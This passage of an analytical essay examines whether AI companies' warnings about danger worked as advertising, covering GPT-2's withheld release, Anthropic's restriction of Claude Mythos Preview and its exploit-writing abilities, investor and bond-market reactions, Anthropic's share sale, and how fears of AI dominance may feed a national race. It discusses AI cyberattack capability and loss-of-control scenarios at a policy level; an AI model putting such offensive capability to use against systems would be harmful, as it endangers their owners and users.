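A warning can sell a product only if listeners conclude that the product is powerful and their interest in its power outweighs their fear. Newport's comparison with Ford is weak on the first condition, because a truck that catches fire is no better at carrying things. The skills that would make an AI system dangerous are mostly the ones that would make it useful, so listeners can reasonably infer usefulness from danger.

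How far listeners should go depends on how often the makers of ordinary products would do the same thing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a product is powerful after its maker has given a warning is

P(powerful | warning) = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

where *p* is the listener's estimate beforehand, *a* is the chance that the maker of a powerful product would give the warning, and *b* is the chance that the maker of an ordinary one would.

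Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's product is powerful, and the company then calls it dangerous. If 60% of makers of powerful products would say this, and perhaps 30% of other makers would too because the claim is easy to make, the listener should raise the estimate to 33%. Refusing to sell the product means giving up revenue, so perhaps only 5% of makers of ordinary products would do it. If 60% of makers of powerful products would, the listener should raise the estimate from 20% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why holding a model back could advertise it better than any statement about its dangers.

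A warning of danger does less to convince people that a product is powerful if they have already used it. A listener who has used a chatbot for months and is 90% sure that it is powerful moves only to 95% on hearing a warning that is easy to make. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out when anyone could try ChatGPT for free.

Whether belief in a product's power makes people want it depends on the kind of danger. If AI causes human extinction, people will die whether or not they subscribed, so selfish customers have little reason to avoid the product and no reason to buy it for protection. A warning that AI can break into computers does give people a reason to buy it, because they can use the same AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

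A general warning also advertises every company in the industry. A bank that decided it needed AI after reading the extinction statement could have bought it from Microsoft, whose chief executive was not giving such warnings.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first well-known language model that a lab held back as too dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that the model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It released a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. Many news reports said that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release.

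OpenAI then released the model in stages so that researchers could study each version and look for misuse before the next came out. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay had become less useful, because two recent computer science graduates had published their own copy in August.

OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so the warning could not have raised its sales, but it could have attracted researchers and investors. Microsoft's first $1 billion came in July, five months after the announcement, though the publicity may not have prompted it. In Hao's account, Gates changed his mind after a demonstration, and a company considering an investment that large did not need to guess the model's abilities from a press release.

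The warning probably had more influence on people who had no access to the model. For nine months, they could read OpenAI's chosen samples but could not test the full model, so they could easily overestimate it. Once OpenAI published it, anyone could see that its writing often drifted off topic. GPT-2 is therefore fairly good evidence that restricting a model brings publicity, but it does little to show that the publicity brought the investment.

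### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because the model had paying customers, close rivals and independent evaluators. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

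Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced.

On the podcast Core Memory, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that he compared the Mythos announcement to building a bomb and then selling a $100 million shelter to selected customers. He thought fear was an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group, though he accepted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. Altman was attacking a direct competitor, and OpenAI had once held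 back a model itself. He also left out that Anthropic was giving away the first $100 million of use, but he was right that it planned to charge afterwards.

Others disagreed about whether the restriction was needed. The software developer Simon Willison wrote the same day that he thought it was (Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release the model and have it err at first toward refusing security requests, because a company learns much more about a model when the public uses it.

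The capability claim was specific enough to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version later completed all of AISI's attack simulations.

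Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs to do both, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

The claim held up for exploits. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had thought the two models were equally good because they looked at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others because they relied on tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

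The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also spending far more on finding flaws, partly with Anthropic's free credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's practical advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

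Anthropic's warning was partly right and perhaps partly exaggerated. Newport told PBS that Mythos was not a revolutionary jump at finding or exploiting flaws, but Epoch's index contradicts him on exploiting them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarming video about the model, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that people in cybersecurity were calmer than governments. But the lack of a disaster by then showed little, because only a limited group of organizations had the model.

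The Mythos case is the best evidence for the advertising argument. By mid-May, large companies and governments were "clamoring" for models of this class, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). They wanted the models because of the danger, to learn what they would face once attackers had the same abilities. Some of the demand went to OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

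It is still hard to say how much of this demand came from the warning. Many of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so they already knew what it could do. An ordinary launch that boasted of finding thousands of new flaws in every major browser would presumably have frightened security departments too. Because the warning was almost the same as the product description, this case is a poor guide to the extinction statement, which warned about systems that nobody had built.

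The warning also hurt Anthropic. By early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. Newport's interviewer on PBS said that by late June the administration had barred foreign nationals from using the tool. Newport suspects that officials felt duped when Anthropic put a similar model on general sale, with added guardrails, after calling the first one too dangerous to release. But Anthropic had written in April that it wanted to make such models widely available once it had better safeguards, so the later release does not show that the warning was insincere.

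### The companies that do not warn

The companies with the most AI to sell have mostly played down its dangers, though they would have had the most reason to emphasize them if talk of extinction sold AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an all-powerful AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

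These companies are at the center of the surge, and their leaders found customers without frightening them.

Altman's statements also became less alarming as OpenAI grew. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* quotes this remark against him. In early 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". By that November he said he didn't think people would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about AI's future didn't mention extinction. Newport noticed a similar change in 2026, when Altman and Amodei softened their predictions about job losses around the time their companies began talking to bankers about selling shares. This suggests they didn't expect fear of job losses to help sell the shares.

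This evidence has a gap because Microsoft was already famous and had a sales force, whereas an unknown lab gains much more from attention of any kind. Alarming talk could have helped OpenAI in 2015 and become a burden once the company had hundreds of millions of users. Altman's record fits that explanation about as well as it fits a sincere change of mind.

Many people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Hinton, who no longer works for Google, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, does not run an AI company either. But their independence makes them more convincing, so if warnings persuade people that AI is powerful, Hinton may promote OpenAI more effectively than Altman does.

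Other industries have usually hidden their dangers. A commenter on Newport's blog pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew by the 1970s that their products posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal it. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes how airlines learned to avoid the subject. By the 1930s, their advertisements left out mountains, night flights and large bodies of water, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am did advertise its security in the 1980s, but a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988. Gioino cites an aviation security expert who says the industry then stopped using the word "safe".

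These comparisons show that companies normally expect danger to put customers off. They can't show that it does so for AI, because a warning that an AI system is dangerous can also suggest that it is capable, whereas a plane's risk of crashing doesn't suggest that it is faster.

### A burning house and a cemetery

In July 2026 Anthropic ran a television advertisement, *There's hope in hard questions*, that tested the public's reaction to danger, probably more directly than the company intended. The agency Mother made it, having just won a major prize at Cannes for its earlier work for Anthropic (Hall (2026), in *Mother’s new Anthropic ad*). The film opened on a burning house, then showed a crowd under facial recognition, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones, while voices asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?"

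Reactions to the Anthropic ad were mixed at best. Landymore (2026) covered it under the title *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Altman said he had thought it was satire. *Either 'profoundly beautiful' or 'dystopian marketing slop'* (Nield, 2026) reports that some viewers found it beautiful and others called it dystopian. Most of these reactions come from journalists, a competitor and people who post about technology, and none of them show whether Anthropic gained or lost subscribers.

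Opinion polls show concern about AI among the wider public. Gioino reports that nearly half of American adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up sharply from a year earlier. In a Pew survey, most Americans said AI was advancing too fast. More than three quarters told Quinnipiac they trust AI only rarely or sometimes.

Use of AI kept rising despite this distrust. This doesn't show that fear attracts users, because people may use AI at work or find it convenient whatever they think of it. The polls also can't show what caused the distrust. Amodei wrote that chief executives' warnings were not to blame, and that the industry had promised benefits such as cures for diseases and had not yet delivered enough of them. He has an obvious interest in that explanation. People also have reasons to dislike AI that are unrelated to extinction, including their electricity bills.

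An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would show one randomly chosen group a warning about extinction, a second group a plain description of what the same AI can do, and a third group nothing about AI. They would then ask everyone how capable they think AI is and how much they would pay for it. If the advertising argument is right, the warning would raise both answers, and by more than the description would. If the warning raised only the estimate of capability, it would have convinced people that AI is powerful without making them willing to pay more for it. The comparison with the plain description matters most because it would separate the effect of mentioning danger from the effect of learning what the AI can do.

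The effect of warnings would probably differ between customers. Gioino thinks that Anthropic's warnings put off the general public but reassured engineers, investors and corporate buyers, who took them as a sign of diligence. A company choosing an AI supplier already knows roughly what the leading models can do and worries about leaks, errors and lawsuits. To that buyer, a supplier that talks openly about risk may look more careful than its competitors. Warnings could then win Anthropic business mainly from OpenAI, with little effect on companies' total spending on AI.

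## How did investors respond to the warnings?

Warnings could also have sped up AI by raising the price investors would pay for shares in the companies that build it. Share prices should have risen when the warnings came out if investors took talk of extinction as a sign of how profitable AI would be, and fallen if they expected the warnings to bring strict laws or scare off customers.

Investors' opinions mattered less in 2023 than they do now. The hyperscalers paid for their data centers mostly out of earnings until 2026, so a higher share price did not directly fund their chip purchases. But it probably encouraged their managers to keep spending, and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic depended on outside money throughout.

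### Event studies

Economists measure the effect of news on a company with an event study. They estimate how its shares would have moved without the news, given what the whole market did, and subtract this from how they actually moved. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = *R* − (α + β × *R*<sub>m</sub>)

Here *R* is the share's return that day, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the market's return, β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is the share's average daily gain when the market does not move. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier trading. For example, *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), a study of how companies' reports affect their share prices, estimates them from 250 days of data and then looks at one, three and five days on either side of each report.

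Suppose a chipmaker has an α of 0.1% and a β of 1.5. If the market rises by 1%, the chipmaker's shares should rise by 1.6%. If they rise by 4% instead, the abnormal return is 2.4%.

That may still be luck. If the abnormal return on an ordinary day has a standard deviation of 2%, researchers would usually want a movement of about 4% before ruling out chance. Widening the window to five days on either side captures leaks and slow reactions but adds noise, raising the required movement to about 13%. A single event therefore needs a large effect to be detectable in one company's shares, so most event studies average over many events or companies.

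### Why the warnings of 2023 are hard to test

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed on 10 March, so investors had a lot to consider besides AI.

It isn't clear which day to study. On 30 March, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) described the letter as the previous day's news, although its official date was a week earlier. The letter had also leaked early, and its list of signers had grown to more than 1,800 by 31 March, as Reuters reported, so investors probably heard about it at different times.

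The extinction statement has a clear date, 30 May, but it came six days after Nvidia's sales forecast. Even a window of three trading days on either side of the statement includes the market's reaction to that forecast. A one-day window avoids this problem, but only a large effect would stand out. Prices should also respond only to new information, and Hinton had left Google four weeks earlier to talk about the same danger.

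The method also cannot show whether investors believed the extinction warning. Extinction would end every company, so fear of it should lower the whole market, and the formula subtracts the market's overall movement. The abnormal return would still show whether AI companies gained or lost compared with other companies, which is what matters for the claim that warnings fed the surge.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of either the letter or the statement. In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) identified times when the shares of major American AI companies swung together while the rest of the market did not, and then looked at what had happened. Her summary lists acquisitions, new products, new versions of old ones, and regulation as coinciding with these shocks, but not public warnings. This suggests that no warning moved AI shares as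 much as a big product launch did, though her method could have missed smaller effects.

Italy went beyond warnings and temporarily banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, another event in the weeks around the pause letter. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the ban did not significantly change the total value of Italian shares. They warn that nobody can accurately estimate how a whole country's shares would have performed without the ban, and suggest that large listed companies may have gained a little protection from smaller rivals. Since even a ban had no clear effect on a national market, an open letter is unlikely to have one.

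### What happened when labs released new models

Researchers know more about how markets respond to AI products than to warnings about AI. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models, to measure how closely each company's shares follow the growth of AI use. In the five days around a release by a leading lab, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.9%, and the evidence for it was weaker. Borri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which companies whose workers' tasks were most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by about 5% after ChatGPT came out.

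These results show the demonstration effect in share prices. The OpenRouter data begin in January 2024, so they can't be used to study the warnings of spring 2023.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi looked mainly at US government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it to the end, and it falls when the bond's price rises. A government bond's payments don't depend on any AI company's profits, so its price is a better guide to how investors see the future in general. In the simplest theory, both hope of an AI boom and fear of extinction should push long-term yields up. People who expect to be much richer later, or who doubt they will be alive, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher yields to attract savers.

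Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Average bond yields fell around these dates by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A drop of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 1%.

To check whether this was luck, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a movement as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side, and about 13% of the time in a window of 30 days.

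They then used forecasts from the site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Users of the site predict when the first general AI system will arrive, and the median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that forecasters took as signs of faster progress.

It is much less clear what investors were thinking. If the simplest theory is right, the average release lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both. An extreme outcome here means human extinction or unlimited plenty. It would be odd if evidence of faster progress made investors think both were less likely. Andrews and Farboodi call these effects large and the theory restrictive,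 and they offer other explanations. For example, AI may enrich wealthy households that put much of the gain into safe bonds.

The study didn't test the warnings, but two of them fall inside its windows. The window around GPT-4 contains both the pause letter and the bank collapse, and the longer window before Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, just reaches back to the extinction statement. But yields still fell around the "faster" releases when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, so the warnings can't explain the result. They also found no clear pattern in Nvidia's share price or in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If new models have no clear effect on the shares of the company that sells the chips, the effect of a letter about those models would be very hard to find.

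The bond result also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 47. He found that yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. Whether forecasters had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later also made no meaningful difference in his sample.

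Björkegren's pattern is roughly what one would expect if investors feared losing control of AI. People who warn about AI often consider open models especially dangerous because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall a model after releasing it. But yields could also rise because open models spread the gains from AI more widely, or because many more companies borrow to use them.

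### News about AI's dangers

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, comes closer to measuring the warnings. She collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned AI and used a word for risk. These articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

Shen used a computer model to find 18 recurring topics in the articles and kept the 14 that dealt with harm from AI. She matched these to the seven kinds of risk in an MIT catalog by how similar their wording was. For each kind of risk that received any weight, she calculated how much unexpected news appeared each day and how strongly each company's shares moved with it.

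Investors usually demand a higher average return for holding shares that do badly in bad times. If shares that move with a certain kind of news earn more on average, economists say the risk from that news is "priced". Shen found reliable evidence of this for only one kind of news, which the catalog labels misinformation. The 20% of shares that moved most with this news beat the 20% that moved least by about half a percent a month after adjusting for other influences. Before adjustment, the gap was 0.43%, which could easily be due to chance.

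The label "misinformation" is misleading, because all the news under it came from a single topic about elections, government policy and the regulation of AI. This news peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, a White House order on AI, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety. Shen concludes that it mostly reflects how clear AI policy is becoming. Companies that invest heavily are especially sensitive to it, presumably because unpredictable rules could hurt them most.

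Warnings about losing control of AI fit best in the catalog's category for AI system safety and failures. None of the 14 topics received any weight in that category, so Shen could not test whether investors price that risk. Her sample includes articles about extinction, such as one about a "godfather of AI" who still feared it, but her method counted their content under other categories. Her result therefore doesn't show how investors reacted to extinction warnings. The warnings may have affected share prices indirectly if they led governments to write rules, which could have helped or hurt AI companies.

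Other work suggests that alarming news is bad for shares in general. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, built an index of uncertainty about AI from newspaper coverage and found that sudden rises in it lower share prices, wages and hours worked. But the index rises sharply around the time of many kinds of notable AI developments, so it can't separate the effect of a warning from that of the event that prompted it.

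In February 2026, one 7,000-word memo did move the market without any new product. It described a scenario in which companies rushed to replace their workers with AI tools that soon became cheap and interchangeable. Markets fell sharply in response, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026). The Spokesman-Review reported that markets rebounded on the Tuesday and quoted Jim Reid, a Deutsche Bank strategist, who thought the memo's "vibes-to-substance ratio is undeniably high".

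Investors do sometimes trade on a frightening essay. They could act on this one by selling shares in the companies that AI seemed likely to replace, but they have no similar trade to make in response to a warning of extinction.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

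Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Many people therefore saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The marketing theory doesn't fit Coxon well, since he was leaving the company and attacking it.

Some politicians demanded action, but investors were mostly calm. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked Naveen Sarma, an S&P analyst, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Sarma answered "No" and said the question didn't necessarily come up in meetings.

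Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on how much revenue the companies could earn, given how fast they had grown. He thought the danger might even help them, because if AI is that powerful, companies and governments that once had a choice will have to buy it to defend themselves. He also thought attention was useful just before a share sale.

Singh's argument fits hacking much better than extinction, because customers can't buy protection against extinction. An investor who accepts the argument anyway has been convinced more by the warning about AI's power than by the warning about disaster, and an honest warning could backfire in this way.

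Other investors saw risks for shareholders. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about ordinary failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after it released a faulty software update.

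A rough calculation shows how much Hubinger's figure would matter to anyone who believed it. A common way to value a share is to divide the coming year's profit *D* by the return *r* that investors require minus the rate *g* at which profits grow. With a yearly chance *h* that everyone dies and the profits stop, the value becomes roughly

*D* / (*r* + *h* − *g*)

If investors require a return of 8% a year and profits grow by 4% a year, a share is worth 25 times its yearly profit. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, and if that yearly risk continues, the share is worth only 20 times its profit. Investors who had ignored extinction and suddenly accepted Hubinger's estimate should therefore have valued nearly all shares about a fifth lower.

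That would have been a historic crash, and Peck's account describes nothing like it. Investors may have disbelieved Hubinger or never thought about his warning in these terms. A few may already have assumed a similar risk and learned nothing new from his post. Their calm is consistent with all of these explanations.

### Anthropic's share sale

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the main risks to buyers in a prospectus. In September, Hoffman and Goswami (2026) were already asking in *How do you price the end of the world?* what the risk sections of Anthropic's and OpenAI's prospectuses might contain, now that fear of extinction had become mainstream. Anthropic's prospectus used the phrase "existential risks", which put the subject in front of buyers in writing. The wording is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship, because companies disclose risks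 partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Reported valuations changed considerably over the year.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, private funding round | – | $965 billion |
| September, press reports before the sale | – | Possibly $2 trillion |
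| November, sale price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | Over $2 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion |

The May figure comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the sale and closing prices. Constantin (2026) reported the first trade in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, and Bhuiyan (2026) reported the closing valuation in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. The $1.3 trillion figure can't be on the same basis as the other valuations, because the shares closed well above the sale price. It probably leaves out shares that Anthropic has promised to staff but not yet issued. By the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure, the company was worth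 about $1.75 trillion at the close.

The offering initially raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had enlarged the sale beforehand, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion at $83 each. Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Existing shareholders received a small part of the proceeds, and Anthropic took in nearly $118 billion, more than half of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

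Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the sale price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This very large gain isn't an abnormal return in the usual sense, because a newly listed company has no earlier prices from which to estimate α and β. The company and its banks also chose the sale price, and they often set it a little low so that the sale succeeds. Anyone who bought at the first trade had lost 13% by the end of the day.

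Demand was strong among large investors and the public. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individuals. Before he rang the opening bell, Amodei said that AI would go very differently if people were "obsessed with safety" than if they paid it little attention.

### Good news, no news or just revenue

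Some of this evidence fits the idea that investors took the warnings as good news. Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55% between May and November, a period that included Coxon's resignation, and Singh gave a reason why danger might be worth money. But the sale price valued the company at a quarter less than the $2 trillion people had talked about in September, which could just as easily suggest that the warnings hurt it. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the September figure was only talk and the whole market was weak by November.

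It is also possible that investors ignored the warnings, as Sarma's answer implies. That would explain the calm in September, but not why Kedrosky and Malek had views about how the danger might reach shareholders.

The evidence best fits the view that investors looked mainly at revenue and cared about warnings only when they seemed likely to affect it. Such investors would react to a memo about companies losing their business to AI, to clearer regulation, and to the chance of a government taking a stake. They would have little reason to react to warnings of extinction, which they can't hedge against and which would make their losses irrelevant. They would also buy Anthropic's shares because its sales were growing fast, regardless of what its staff said about the next decade.

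This conclusion rests on a handful of interviews from one week and on studies of related questions. That evidence could easily miss a modest effect, such as the extinction statement leading a fund manager to take AI seriously for the first time in 2023. A large effect would probably have shown up in what investors told reporters or in the list of events that shook AI shares.

Fear of AI did attract investment when labs were small, as when Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million round. Anthropic's 2026 offering raised about 750 times as much, from investors who could judge the company by its sales.

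## Did the warnings push governments to compete?

Investors seem to have paid attention to warnings mainly when sales were at stake. Governments have another reason to care, because a technology that could endanger everyone might also let one country dominate the rest. Officials who came to believe this could have sped up AI by funding it or by removing rules that slowed companies down.

### How a danger can look like a prize

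Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this belief the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralize its rivals' defenses easily and then stay in charge.

The argument starts with AI taking over AI research. Progress would then no longer depend on how many human experts a country has, and the country with the best AI would improve it faster than any other country could. That country could then use its AI to develop weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, or missile defenses good enough to defeat a nuclear strike.

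A small lead could matter a great deal if research sped up in this way. If one country is six months behind another and AI's capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable as the other country's. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader's AI is still about 1.4 times as capable after its first doubling, but nearly five times as capable ten and a half months later. These numbers are invented, and shortages of chips or electricity might prevent any such acceleration.

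People who expect AI to cause human extinction largely agree with the dominance doctrine about AI's speed and power. But the doctrine assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, and they think nobody is on track to manage that. An official who believes everything in an extinction warning except the part about losing control will therefore want to build superintelligence first.

Even officials who fully believe the warning may decide to race. Suppose racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of extinction and cuts the chance that a rival wins by 40 points. A government would then race if it thought losing was more than a quarter as bad as extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a similar point that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.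 They recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

Talk of a race can also help to start one, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. If American officials say they are racing China, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up, whatever they had planned, and the Americans can then cite this as proof of a race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, took up their argument and added that people who think they are in a race tend to treat ethical questions as impediments. In June 2026 a group of British experts also warned that describing AI as a race could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

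The race narrative is the claim that companies or nations are in a contest for AI that someone will win. People can make that claim without mentioning danger. To blame the warnings for pushing governments to compete, critics need to show that fear of AI helped persuade officials they were in a race, because ordinary rivalry with China might have persuaded them anyway.

### China's plan and the chip controls

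In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Two months earlier, DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. That left very little time for the match to shape a national plan, but AlphaGo had also beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. If those matches influenced Beijing, they did so by showing what AI could do, rather than by warning of its dangers. Fear of AI may still have contributed indirectly, since it had helped to create DeepMind.

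American fears of losing an AI race to China began with that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Companies soon found the fear useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He had already dismissed fear of an AI takeover, so his argument about competition clearly didn't depend on believing in that danger.

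Defense companies made the same argument to the Pentagon, whose request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 request was still less than 1% of the four biggest hyperscalers' capital spending that year. If governments did speed up AI, most of the effect must have come through something other than defense budgets.

Sam Altman, who did fear AI, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI instead got its first billion dollars from Microsoft.

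In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them. ChatGPT came out the following month, so neither the chatbot nor the warnings of 2023 can have caused these controls.

Older warnings may have somewhat influenced the policy through the people who wrote it. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, the key work came from a few officials with ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy helped fund. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led. Transformer says the policy partly reflected a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

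This is suggestive, but a man's earlier research does not show why he later supported a policy. There were also conventional reasons for the controls. In 2021 an official commission on AI and national security, which Schmidt chaired, warned about China's progress and recommended tighter restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The commission included many people from the industry.

The controls are also an odd example of speeding up AI, since they were meant to slow China down, although they may have sped China up in the long run. In July 2026 Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

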